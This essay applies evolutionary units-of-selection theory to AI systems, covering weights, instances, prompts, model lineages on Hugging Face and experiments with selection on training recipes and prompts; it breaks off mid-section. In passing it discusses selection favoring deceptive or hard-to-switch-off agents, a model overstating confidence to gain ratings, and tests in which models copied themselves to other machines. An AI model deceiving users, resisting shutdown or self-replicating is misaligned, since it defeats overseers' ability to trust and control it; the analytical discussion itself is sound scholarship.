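# Units of selection and measures of fitness among AI systems

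## What a unit of selection is

In evolutionary biology, a unit of selection is an entity on which natural selection acts. It can be a gene, an organism, a group, or anything else whose success or failure at surviving and reproducing changes the makeup of a population. Biologists and philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1960s about which entities qualify. Some writers on AI risk have since applied the theory to AI systems. They argue that these systems vary, pass on their features and spread at different rates, so natural selection will shape them much as it shaped animals, perhaps in ways that are bad for humans. The same disagreement arises for AI, because a claim about which systems selection favors means little until someone specifies which things are competing and how to measure their success.

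Suppose a company that sells a chatbot replaces the model behind it with a newer one, as is common in the industry. The product keeps its name, subscribers and price, and the written instructions that make the chatbot cheerful carry over with a few edits. The engineers trained the new model from scratch, partly on conversations the old one had produced, and the old model's file is now stored but unused. The old model is extinct if we count files in use, but nothing has died if we count products. The cheerful persona is as common as ever, the company is richer, and some of the old model's habits of speech may persist in the new one, which contains none of its parts. It is unclear which of these has succeeded, and biology has no ready answer because animals do not swap their genomes during their lives.

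### The parts of an AI system

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds to text. The weights are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy exactly. An instance is one running copy of the model, together with the conversation it is handling and any memory the operator has attached. A popular model runs as many instances at once, all with identical weights.

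A system prompt is the standing text that configures an instance, including its name, its job, and the subjects it should avoid. Together with training, the prompt can lead the model to adopt a persona, a recognizable character or style of behavior. Fine-tuning is further training of existing weights on new data, which produces an altered copy of the original. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so the student model can pick up much of the teacher's behavior without receiving any of its weights.

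### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, and most arguments about selection outside ordinary biology start from them. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behavior (variation). Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population evolves. For example, if some deer in a herd run faster than others, they escape predators more often and leave more fawns. Their fawns tend to be fast too, so the herd's average speed rises.

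The three conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin explicitly allowed cultural as well as genetic inheritance. They also do not require competition for a scarce resource. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Lewontin thought the same principles could apply to anything from prebiotic molecules to ecosystems. This generality lets anyone apply them to software, but it is much easier to argue that some kind of thing could meet the conditions than to show that selection among such things has changed anything. Lewontin complained that for units other than the individual organism there was plenty of theory and almost no direct experimental or field evidence.

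Of the three, heredity needs the most care when the subject is AI. It is not enough that each generation looks roughly like the last. Descendants have to resemble their own ancestors more than they resemble the rest of the population. One common measure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives with the caveat that it is not fully general, is the slope of the line that predicts the offspring's trait from the parent's:

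heritability = Cov(parent, offspring) / Var(parent)

A slope of 1 means that offspring fully reproduce the differences between their parents, and a slope of 0 means that a parent's trait does not predict its offspring's. Suppose chatbots differ in how often they apologize, but each new one gets its rate of apology from the public web rather than from its predecessor. The slope is then 0, and the commercial success of a very apologetic model does not make the next generation more apologetic.

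Philosophers still argue over how general the recipe is. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) traces most of the challenges to the question of genetic drift (chance changes in frequency), but still accepts Lewontin's version as a reasonable summary. The paper also limits the rate of variation, because changes can accumulate only if new variation does not swamp the old.

### Replicators, vehicles, interactors and lineages

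Lewontin's conditions describe a population but do not specify the roles of its members. The zoologist Richard Dawkins named two of these roles, the replicator and the vehicle. He defined a replicator as anything of which copies are made. A gene is the standard biological example, and a weight file is the obvious one in AI. A gene needs the machinery of the cell to be copied, and a weight file needs a computer. A vehicle is a relatively discrete entity that houses replicators and helps them spread, such as the body of a deer. A running instance is a fair AI counterpart because it holds the weights in working memory, and if it answers customers well, its operator has a reason to run more copies.

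The philosopher David Hull thought that the term "vehicle" relied too much on the image of genes riding in bodies. He replaced it with "interactor", an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that makes some replicators spread more than others. A peppered moth is an interactor because a bird eats or misses the whole moth, not just its genes for wing color. A chatbot product is also an interactor, because a dissatisfied customer who cancels rejects its weights, system prompt, content filters and price together. An interactor can itself be a replicator rather than something that contains one. Some stretches of DNA spread within a genome because of their own properties, so they are both replicators and interactors. A weight file that attracts downloads because it is small enough to run on a laptop would also be both.

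Hull's remaining term is the lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants connected by copying or inheritance. Lineages, rather than individuals, are what evolve. A line of deer can become faster over generations, and a line of models can change through successive rounds of fine-tuning from a base model. *What Is a Lineage?* (2022) argues that evolutionary theory, the reconstruction of family trees and developmental biology each use a different notion of lineage. The term is also ambiguous for chatbots, since releases that share a brand may have no weights in common.

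The replicator has attracted more criticism than the rest of the scheme. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, points out that if replication requires only a resemblance and some causal link between the old object and the new, human thumbs are replicators. By that standard, so is any stock phrase that turns up in one chatbot after another. James Griesemer proposed a stricter idea, reproduction, in which part of the parent's material becomes part of the offspring. Godfrey-Smith objects that this excludes retroviruses, whose sequence passes from RNA to DNA and back without any strand of the parent ending up in the descendant. A weight file sent across a network also shares no matter with the original, so the broader notion of copying seems right for software.

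Lewontin's recipe does not require replicators in this sense. Any positive heritability is enough, and Godfrey-Smith concludes that replicators are not essential to evolution. A distilled model that only partly resembles its teacher could therefore belong to an evolving population, although nobody copied a file to make it.

### Lloyd's four questions

Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of biology, found that replicators and interactors still did not cover everything people meant by "unit of selection". Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) separates four questions that people have discussed under that term: which entity interacts with the environment as a whole, which passes on its structure in copies, which benefits in the long run, and which carries the adaptations that selection has produced. The same entity may be the answer to more than one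 of these questions, but it need not be.

For the retired chatbot, the first two questions are fairly easy to answer. The product was the interactor, because subscribers and reviewers dealt with it as a whole. The system prompt passed on its structure nearly word for word, and the old model's conversational habits passed on theirs in diluted form. The old weights did not pass on their structure at all.

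The question about adaptations is harder because biologists use the word in two senses. In the weaker sense, an adaptation is any trait that became common through selection. The dark color of some peppered moths qualifies, although it existed before industrial soot favored it and selection only made it more common. In the stronger sense, an adaptation is a design that has accumulated beyond the original range of variation, like the specialized beaks of Darwin's finches. If customers drift toward the more flattering of two existing chatbots, flattery is an adaptation only in the weaker sense. If many rounds of selection produced an elaborate means of keeping users attached that no early model had in any form, it would be an adaptation in the stronger sense.

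According to Lloyd's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, the most common mistake in this literature is to find an interactor at some level and assume that it must have adaptations of its own. For instance, companies rise and fail as wholes, but this alone does not show that selection has designed any feature of a company. Lloyd adds that Lewontin's recipe, as he wrote it, concerns interactors and does not address design. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*, some philosophers would reserve "levels of selection" for the debate about interactors and "units of selection" for the debate about replicators.

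The remaining question is who benefits from selection. Dawkins held that replicators are the ultimate beneficiaries of evolution, and that bodies merely serve them. Godfrey-Smith regards most of this language as metaphor. There are facts about which entities survived and multiplied because of some trait, but he thinks there is no further fact about who ultimately gained. This seems right for chatbots too. Once we know that the prompt survived, the old weights fell out of use and the shareholders made money, it is hard to see what else there is to find out.

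### Lewontin's conditions applied to AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023) applies the recipe to AI. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition among companies and militaries will favor selfish AI agents. He calls behavior selfish if it spreads an agent's information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. He expects variation because different users want different agents, and differences in fitness because agents that are more accurate, cheaper or harder to switch off will spread further. He considers heredity, which he calls retention, straightforward because it only requires that later AIs copy, learn from or are influenced by earlier ones. He supports this low bar with the Price equation, an identity that describes how the average trait in a population changes and requires similarity between generations but no copying.

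In the slides for a lecture of the same title, Hendrycks names three routes by which retention can happen:

- Copying, as when someone downloads a model and runs it.
- Modification, which takes in fine-tuning but also training a new model from scratch with an architecture and datasets that worked before.
- Imitation, in which AIs learn behaviors from other AIs.

These routes transmit different things. Copying transmits weights, and fine-tuning transmits them with changes. Training from scratch transmits only a method, which belongs to a company or a research community more than to any model. Imitation transmits behavior, even between firms that share no files. Hendrycks variously describes agents, designs, models and information as what propagates, without settling on one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks (2023)*, which draws heavily on his paper, likewise requires "differences between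 individuals" without defining an individual AI. Hendrycks's standard for retention is also looser than heredity in the sense above. For example, if every laboratory reuses the same public datasets, each new model will resemble earlier models in general but won't resemble its own predecessor more than the others.

One of Hendrycks's examples from outside AI has the same ambiguity. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft issued a final version in 2022 and moved on to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Hendrycks reads this as Chrome's success in propagating its information. That is correct if we count code, but if we count products, Edge is one of Chrome's rivals, and if we count companies, Microsoft is still in the browser business.

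The choice of unit also affects Hendrycks's main conclusion. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic if the unit is the bee, but selfish if the unit is the information she shares with her sisters and the queen. Hendrycks, who discusses this case in an appendix, usually takes the second view, so he calls an AI selfish even when it is altruistic toward other AIs, as long as it is not altruistic toward humans. An AI instance might shut down promptly on request, and its good conduct might persuade customers to buy more of the same model. The instance would have sacrificed itself, but the sales would increase the fitness of its weight file. "Natural selection favors selfish AIs" could therefore be true of the file and false of the instance. The two readings raise different concerns, because most people would want an AI to obey a shutdown request.

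Meeting Lewontin's conditions also does not necessarily produce the traits that Hendrycks fears, such as deception and self-preservation. The conditions give a reason to expect only some change in a population. For selection to make deceptive agents common, some variants must already deceive and spread faster because of it, or the ability to deceive must build up over many generations. Either is possible, but each needs its own evidence.

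### Fitness

Hendrycks defines the fitness of an AI system as its degree of propagation, and the slides go further, describing the maximization of the logarithm of the "space-time volume" that a system's information occupies. Taken literally, this would give a high score to a retired weight file with backups on a thousand idle disks. It is more useful to define fitness as an expected contribution to a later population, relative to rivals. A statement about fitness then needs a unit, a comparison group and a time span. Lewontin describes an experiment that shows why. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues grew RNA molecules in a test tube and obtained a mutant that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes; without it, both doubled every minute. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original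 by about 35 to 1 after twenty minutes with the inhibitor and by less than 1.5 to 1 after two minutes. Without the inhibitor, their numbers would stay equal. The unit in that experiment was clearly the molecule, since there was nothing else to count. For the retired chatbot, the answer depends on the unit as well as the time span. Over one quarter, the old model's running instances left no successors, but over two years its conversations may have shaped several models, including some that its maker does not own.

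## Model weights and model families

A weight file is the nearest thing in AI to a genome, since developers copy it and alter it to make new models. But when people say that one model descends from another, they may mean that someone copied the file, fine-tuned it, merged it with others, or trained a successor from scratch by a similar method. The descendant may therefore have all of its ancestor's weights or none of them. In the strict sense, a family is a group of models that descend from shared weights, but companies use the word for whatever they release under one brand.

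### How one model descends from another

Copying is the most faithful form of descent. A copy has the same weights as the original, so any trait that depends on the weights alone has a heritability of 1. Exact copying creates no new variants. If people download model A a thousand times as often as model B, A becomes more common, but the population still contains only A and B. Many of the copies people run are slightly inexact because someone has quantized the weights, which means rounding each one so that the file fits on a smaller machine. Mild rounding changes nearly every weight but changes behavior very little.

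Fine-tuning supplies variation. Turtel points out in *Darwin's LLMs*, a blog essay on natural selection in AI, that a fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's traits unless the new training overwrites them. Some traits are therefore inherited more faithfully than others. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on contracts, for example, the new model may keep its parent's fluency in French but lose the parent's humor. Some developers instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the parent's behavior while leaving the parent's weights unchanged. An adapter does nothing without its parent, so everyone who uses one also has to keep a copy of the parent.

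Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model. The simplest method averages corresponding weights, which makes sense only if the models have the same architecture and works best if they also share an ancestor. Nineteenth-century critics of Darwin worried about this kind of inheritance because averaging destroys variation. If a weight has variance V in a population, the average of two unrelated parents' values has variance V/2, so a population that reproduced only by random merging would lose half its variance every generation. Genes avoid this problem because offspring inherit them whole. Some merges come closer to genetic inheritance by taking entire layers from one parent and the remaining layers from another. It is hard to predict which traits survive a merge, because averaging two models' weights does not necessarily average their behavior.

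A successor trained from scratch inherits no weights. Its developers start from random numbers and reuse an architecture, tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces), dataset or training procedure that worked before. They may also distill the older model into it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry reports in his essay *The Selfish Machine* that Hendrycks treats GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as generations in a line of descent. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion, so nearly all of GPT-3's weights have no counterpart in GPT-2. OpenAI carried over a design and a way of training it.

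It is hard to tell how faithful this sort of inheritance is, because models can be alike without being related. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) proves that if two models both reach the lowest possible prediction error on the same data, and do so in the simplest way available, they must distinguish exactly the same states of the world. Real training does not reach that optimum, but the proof suggests how two laboratories could arrive at similar models with no descent between them. GPT-3 may resemble GPT-2 partly because OpenAI reused its recipe and partly because both learned from text on the internet, as their rivals did, so only a resemblance that the rivals do not share is evidence of heredity.

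### Family trees on Hugging Face

The richest data on descent among models come from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models there, including the links that uploaders log between a model and its parent. One of the family trees in these records begins with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and has 147 members over five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized versions. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Across the site, too, quantized models and adapters are much less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants. A few lines of descent run to nearly forty generations.

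To study heredity, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, which are short structured records of details such as each model's license, languages, task and software library. They counted the terms in each record, gave more weight to rare ones, and scored the similarity of any two records between 0 and 1. They sampled pairs of relatives from the fine-tuning trees, leaving out merges so that each model had only one parent. They also tried two other measures of similarity, applied all three to the longer descriptions called model cards, and found the same general results.

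Models from the same family were considerably more alike than random pairs, as heredity requires. Surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, whereas random mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose each child's record differs from the parent's by an independent random change whose squared size is s² on average. The average squared distance is then s² between parent and child, and 2s² between two siblings. If all the children also undergo the same change, of size d, the parent–child squared distance rises to d² + s², but the sibling squared distance is still 2s² because the shared change cancels out. Siblings are therefore closer to each other than to their parent whenever d² is greater than s². The study's similarity score is not a squared distance, but the same reasoning applies, so fine-tuned models must be changing in much the same direction as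 their siblings.

Laufer and colleagues traced that direction for several traits. The license changed in about 15 percent of 320,065 parent–child links, usually from restrictive commercial terms to more permissive ones, and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's license. The stated task changed in 23 percent of links, often from a basic one, such as filling in missing words, to text generation or classification. Models that list many languages tend to have children that list only English. A child's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30 percent of derivative models have cards labeled as automatically generated.

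High mutation rates make it harder for a population to accumulate adaptations. If every generation had an independent 15 percent chance of changing its license, only about 44 percent of lines would still have the original license after five generations. The same calculation for the task gives 27 percent.

In the Price equation, selection accounts only for the change that occurs because some models leave more descendants than others. A trend between parents and children belongs instead to imperfect inheritance. For example, licenses could become more permissive simply because uploaders prefer permissive licenses when they publish, even if models with such licenses leave no more descendants than any others. The drifts that Laufer and colleagues measured are changes between parent and child. They interpret these drifts as responses to environmental pressures, such as demand for products in English,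 and they may be right. But pressure on what uploaders choose to write or build is different from selection among models.

The other limitation is that the study relies on metadata rather than weights. If a popular fine-tuning program adds the same tags to every model it produces, siblings will look alike even if they behave quite differently. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the site's fields and automatic documentation may have affected their data. Their study is good evidence of how people reuse and label models, but weaker evidence of how much behavior passes from one model to the next.

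### Whole models, recipes or patterns of weights

Writers who accept that selection acts on AI disagree about what it acts on. For Dalla Riva, it acts on whole trained models and the lineages they form. He treats a trained model with frozen weights as the organism, fine-tuning, distillation and next-generation training as its forms of reproduction, and changes to the architecture or the data as mutations. He compares the spread of a technique between laboratories to horizontal gene transfer. The inherited trait is the model's encoding, which is the set of distinctions between states of the world that affect its predictions. For example, if a model predicts the same next symbols whether or not the brackets in a program match, its encoding does not distinguish those two states.

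A whole model is a good interactor because users respond to its performance as a unit and benchmarks measure it that way. It is a replicator only when someone copies its weights. If a developer trains the successor from scratch, the old weights are not passed on, and their encoding can at best arise again. Dalla Riva's account can accommodate this because, like Lewontin's recipe, it requires offspring to resemble their parents but does not require copying.

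The engineer Eric Drexler instead writes in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (the weights), architectures, training procedures and the curation of datasets, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Training favors parameter settings that reduce error, and researchers keep the architectures that learn efficiently and the procedures that reliably yield useful systems. None of these processes targets a system's own persistence. He also stresses that innovations move freely between teams through papers and shared code, whereas bats could never acquire the wings of birds.

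Architectures and training procedures are plausible replicators, because people copy the code and imitate the publications. They are poor interactors, because nobody can use an architecture until someone has trained a model with it, and then it is the model that succeeds or fails. Much of the disagreement between Drexler and Dalla Riva therefore comes from answering different questions, since Drexler lists what people pass on and Dalla Riva names what they test. Drexler even accepts that developers deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes, which is selection among whole systems.

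Drexler denies that these systems face pressure to survive, but in nature too, survival is the result of selection rather than a separate test. Developers keep useful models in service, much as fast deer survive because they can escape predators. Drexler's claim is easier to defend if he means that a model's own efforts to protect itself contribute little to its survival, because people decide which models to keep.

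In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes Drexler's sentence in support of a stronger claim, that a deceptive language model has no stake in deceiving anyone once it is in use because its future propagation does not depend on whether the deception works. This is usually true of a single conversation but could easily be false over millions of them. If a model overstated its confidence and users rated it more highly as a result, its developer would have a reason to keep it in service and build on it. Deceptive behavior would then affect the model's propagation through the developer's decisions. How strong such effects are is an empirical question.

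Turtel argues that the replicators are not whole models but the particular traits and patterns of weights that make people more likely to copy a model, with the model as only their vehicle. The argument follows Dawkins, who preferred genes to whole genomes partly because sexual reproduction breaks up genomes every generation, so only short stretches of DNA last long enough for selection to sort them. That reason mostly does not apply to models, because copying and fine-tuning are asexual. Every pattern in a weight file is passed on with all the others, so a useless pattern can spread as fast as a valuable one.

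Merging could separate them, and Laufer and colleagues compare it to sexual reproduction, but they found that merges are much rarer than other kinds of descent. They suggest that if merging became common, nearly all the models on Hugging Face might be connected in one network. Turtel's unit would make more sense then.

It is also hard to tell when two models contain the same pattern. A network's internal units can swap places, along with their connections, without changing its output, so two files that look unrelated may compute the same function. Dalla Riva observes that researchers have no unique, theory-independent way to read a model's representation from its weights or activity, so he defines encodings by behavior. Turtel mentions traits and patterns of weights together, but a reluctance to give medical advice might depend on quite different weights in different models, and it could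 spread by imitation even if no pattern of weights did.

### Is gradient descent a selection process?

Drexler includes parameters among the things selected, while Dalla Riva considers training within a single run to be "developmental optimisation", more like the growth of an organism than the evolution of a population. The usual training method is gradient descent. Software measures the model's error on some data, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it:

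θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. The software repeats this step many times.

There is something to be said for calling this selection. Gradient descent works by small local changes and has no foresight, as natural selection does, and one could describe each step as a contest among all possible small changes in which the steepest improvement wins. The mathematics is also similar. Suppose someone made many copies of a model, altered each slightly at random, and let each leave descendants in proportion to its score f. The average weights would then change by the covariance between score and weights, divided by the average score f̄. If the random changes are small and have variance σ² in every direction, that comes to approximately

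Δθ̄ = Cov(f, θ) / f̄ ≈ σ²∇f / f̄

If f rises as the error falls, this points in the same direction as a step of gradient descent. The population finds that direction by trial and error, while the training software calculates it.

*Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) argues that natural selection, by adjusting the relationships within and between organisms, can do some of what a neural network does when it learns. It uses results about learning to explain how evolution might improve its own capacity to adapt. The parallel concerns what the two processes can accomplish and does not imply that a training run involves a population.

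Ordinary gradient descent has only one set of weights at a time, so it doesn't meet Lewontin's condition of variation among individuals. The changes that the software does not make never exist as models, so they cannot leave fewer descendants than the change it does make. Drexler himself also notes that a failed organism contributes nothing to later generations, whereas an unsuccessful intermediate state in training still helps to determine the next step. "Development" therefore seems the better description of a single run. But if a laboratory trains twenty models with different settings and continues with the best one, it is selecting among runs, and the twenty finished models are a population.

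### When models form a Darwinian population

Dalla Riva's Proposition 43 gives the conditions under which a collection of models would be a Darwinian population over some period, assuming the tasks the models face stay roughly the same. Descendants must inherit substantial structure from their parents, which can be weights, architecture, tokenizer, training recipe or data. Inherited modifications must make the lineages differ in their encodings. Developers must be more likely to copy, keep or build on lineages that do well in use, and a lineage's success must depend on the performance of the whole model.

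The requirement about inheritance is about as weak as Hendrycks's standard for retention, because reusing the same public data as everyone else could satisfy it. Proposition 44 asks for more. It gives the conditions under which standard equations from population genetics would describe the models:

- Each lineage has a fixed encoding while it is in use.
- Its expected fitness depends only on how well that encoding performs, and not on which other models are common.
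- Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness.
- Its offspring inherit its encoding, apart from mutations that occur with set probabilities.
- The next generation depends only on the present one, with no separate influence from earlier history.

One measure of fitness that fits these conditions is

F(p) = C − Δ(p)

where p is an encoding, C is a constant, and Δ(p) is the extra prediction error that results from merging states that the tasks distinguish. If the conditions hold, selection tends to reduce this extra error, so the models come to track the distinctions that matter for their tasks. The population may still settle on an inferior encoding if mutation cannot reach a better one.

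Dalla Riva does not claim that the AI industry meets these conditions, and he finds them more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets. He is not troubled that engineers design mutations rather than relying on random ones, or that laboratories borrow one another's architectures, because these departures may only speed up the search for the same result. He is more concerned about changes in what counts as success, which occur when tasks shift quickly, when engineers change the objective, or when a model's fitness depends heavily on its rivals.

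In a market, a model's success probably depends on its rivals. The second-best coding model at a given price may attract few customers, but would attract many with the same encoding if the best one disappeared. Prices and existing contracts also affect which models people use, regardless of their encodings.

Dalla Riva tested selection under more favorable conditions, with very small transformers (the type of network behind most language models). He trained them on programs in Lisp, a language that uses many nested brackets. In one experiment, each training recipe had a heritable trait α, the fraction of the training code that kept its brackets. The training data had no labels for whether brackets matched. He then measured how much better a trained model predicted valid code than code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was effectively zero (−0.002) at α = 0, 0.46 at α = 0.1, and 0.78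 at α = 1.

He also simulated a population of recipes in which those with higher-scoring models were more likely to become parents. Average α rose unevenly from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations.

In a companion experiment, Dalla Riva labeled each piece of code by whether its brackets balanced, and α controlled how much labeled code went into training. The error in predicting the label on new code fell from 25.6 at α = 0 to 0.19 at α = 1, and selection raised average α from 0.46 to 0.92. As he recognizes, this experiment is less informative because the models trained on the same kind of label they were tested on.

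It is not surprising that α increased. The difference between the selected parents' average α and the whole population's average is

ᾱ_parents − ᾱ = Cov(f, α) / f̄

Suppose half the recipes have α = 0.2 and fitness 1, and the other half have α = 0.8 and fitness 3. The covariance is 0.3 and the average fitness is 2, so the average α rises by 0.15, from 0.5 to 0.65. In the bracket experiments, more bracketed or labeled code led to better scores, and better scores led to more offspring, so the covariance would be positive apart from chance. Dalla Riva warns that the covariance need not be positive elsewhere. If some kind of extra training improves a proxy but makes the model worse at its actual job, selection for good performance may not favor more of that training.

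The experiments show that selection among finished models can change how later models are trained, even when the training data contain no answers to the test. But they fit awkwardly with the view that whole models are the units of selection, because what passed from one generation to the next was α, a property of the recipe. The recipes were the replicators and the models were the interactors, which is closer to Drexler's list than to Dalla Riva's own description.

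### When a name outlives its weights

Names are an unreliable guide to families. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 is a set of models of different sizes, and Hugging Face lists each size as a separate base model. Laufer and colleagues therefore place the versions with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion weights in different families, although the two share a brand and presumably much of a training recipe. Conversely, someone can lightly fine-tune a model and release it under an unrelated name, even though it keeps nearly all of its parent's weights.

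For a commercial product such as the retired chatbot, the mismatch affects which weight file gets credit for success. The new weight file gained the subscribers that the old one had attracted, although it inherited none of the old one's weights. Anyone who treats the brand as one continuous lineage will overlook this head start.

The weight file can also stop being the interactor while people are still using it. Drexler points out that a single AI system may now consist of dozens of models started on demand for brief tasks. If customers abandon such a system, it may be impossible to tell which model disappointed them, and the developer may replace one and keep the rest. A model that switches between adapters for different jobs raises a similar problem for Dalla Riva, because it has no single encoding that all the jobs could test. In both cases the weight files are still replicators, but the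 product's success or failure is poor evidence about any one of them.

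## Running instances, prompts and personas

A weight file has no effect until someone runs it, so users always interact with an instance. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the high cost of training one model over millions of instances. The count is even higher if every new conversation is a separate instance. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, estimated that OpenAI's model GPT-4o had about 15.8 billion such instances between April 1 and August 7, 2025. The estimate assumes that each of ChatGPT's 190 million daily users started one conversation a day and that GPT-4o handled 65 percent of them. If selection acted on instances, the population would therefore be very large.

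### Why most instances leave no descendants

Instances of one model behave differently. They have different conversations and system prompts, and the software usually chooses each word partly at random, so even identical questions can get different answers. They also differ in how long they last, since users continue some conversations for hours and abandon others after one reply. But the heritability of these differences is 0, because a conversation does not change the weights and each new instance starts from the same file. If an instance produces an unusually clear explanation of mortgages and its user stays for three hours, the next user is no more likely to get a clear explanation than earlier users were.

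The instances of one model all come from the same weight file, not from one another. They are a bit like the cells of an animal's body. A liver cell that works badly may lower the animal's chance of breeding, but the animal's offspring do not inherit what happened to that cell. Instances still matter to selection as interactors because their behavior can affect how many copies an operator runs, although one good conversation makes almost no difference. A flaw in the weights can make a large difference, since every instance has it and they may all fail in the same way.

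In controlled tests, some models have copied themselves to another machine when researchers gave them the tools and access to do it, but in ordinary use people decide how many instances run and when they stop.

The boundary between one instance and another is not always clear. A single copy of the weights in a computer's memory can serve many conversations at once, and a conversation can continue after the model that began it is retired. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, conversations started with GPT-4o now continue with newer models. The transcript stays the same while the weights change, so the later replies inherit only text from the earlier ones.

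### Inheritance through saved text

Saved memory is the simplest way for one instance to affect later ones. Lopez notes that on April 10, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to remember past chats. Something a user said in April could then change how a new instance answered the same user in May. This is a sort of heredity, but it rarely leads to selection, because each user's memory normally stays in that user's account. A line of instances that continues without branching cannot become more common. It can only outlast other lines, as when someone keeps using a chatbot that remembers her children's names and drops one that doesn't.

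Branching begins when someone copies the saved text. Many businesses run agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a database. An agent's configuration includes its system prompt, its tools and often a file of notes. Suppose one of a firm's support agents records that customers calm down sooner if it asks for the order number first, and the firm copies those notes to fifty new agents. All fifty inherit what one instance learned from its work. Genes don't pass on learning this way, since a deer that learns to avoid a road does not have fawns that avoid it from birth. With copied notes, useful changes can come from experience as well as from chance.

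Prompts are easy to copy exactly and easy to vary. People paste them from websites, change a line and share the result, or ask a model to rewrite them. A prompt can also move from one model family to another, which a pattern of weights usually cannot, but it may not produce the same behavior there. An instruction to be brief could make one model concise and another curt, so a prompt's heredity might be perfect for its text but much lower for the behavior it produces.

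Prompts can also outlast the weights people wrote them for. Many ChatGPT users have built custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot with their own instructions. When OpenAI retired the models behind some of these, it automatically moved each one to the closest newer model. The configuration survived, although it can do nothing without a model to run it.

### A simulated market of prompts

The clearest evidence that selection can act on prompts comes from an experiment by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In each of 25 rounds, they gave all twenty agents the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents ran on the same weights, those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. Claude had written the starting prompts by varying a plain two-sentence description of an arithmetic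 service. The experimenters switched off the model's extended thinking, so any working had to appear in its ordinary output. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and were not told that they were in a market.

Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token condition, errors cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) of output. An agent left the population when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, a program picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent started with the rewritten prompt and 1,000 units.

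In a third, neutral condition without money, the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewrites of randomly chosen prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each of the three conditions ten times, using the same ten sets of problems.

We can work out from these rules what an agent needed in order to survive. If an agent in the accuracy condition is right with probability p, its average gain per round is

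100 − 500(1 − p) = 500p − 400

so it breaks even when it is right 80 percent of the time. Only 37 percent of the answers were correct in the first round, which implies an average loss of 215 units a round and bankruptcy after about five rounds. In the token condition an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. The first answers averaged 309, so the typical loss was almost the same. In both markets, a typical starting agent would soon be bankrupt.

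The populations then moved in opposite directions:

| Average over ten runs | Accuracy condition | Token condition | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, round 1 to round 25 | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
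| Final agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Late prompts in the accuracy condition told agents to work through each problem step by step and check their calculations. Those in the token condition contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The average answer in that market was still 60 tokens above the break-even point in the last round, which helps explain why about two agents a round kept going bankrupt.

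Nobody in the token condition paid for wrong answers or charged for right ones. Accuracy collapsed because Claude usually needs to write out its working to multiply five-digit numbers, so prompts that saved tokens also caused mistakes. Biologists call such traits correlated and have a standard equation for the result. If selection acts only on token use (T), accuracy (A) changes by

Δz̄_A = G_AT β_T

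where G_AT is the inherited covariance between the two traits and β_T is the strength of selection on token use. The covariance here was positive and selection favored fewer tokens, so accuracy fell as well. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was nearly as high in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so selection had not created it.

### Selection or biased rewriting

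A population of prompts could change without selection if the rewriting were biased. For example, a model that rewrites a short instruction may tend to add detail, and more detailed prompts may lead to more careful arithmetic. The neutral condition checks for this by keeping variation and heredity but removing any link between an agent's performance and its chance of having descendants. In terms of the Price equation, any trend that remains, apart from chance, comes from imperfect inheritance.

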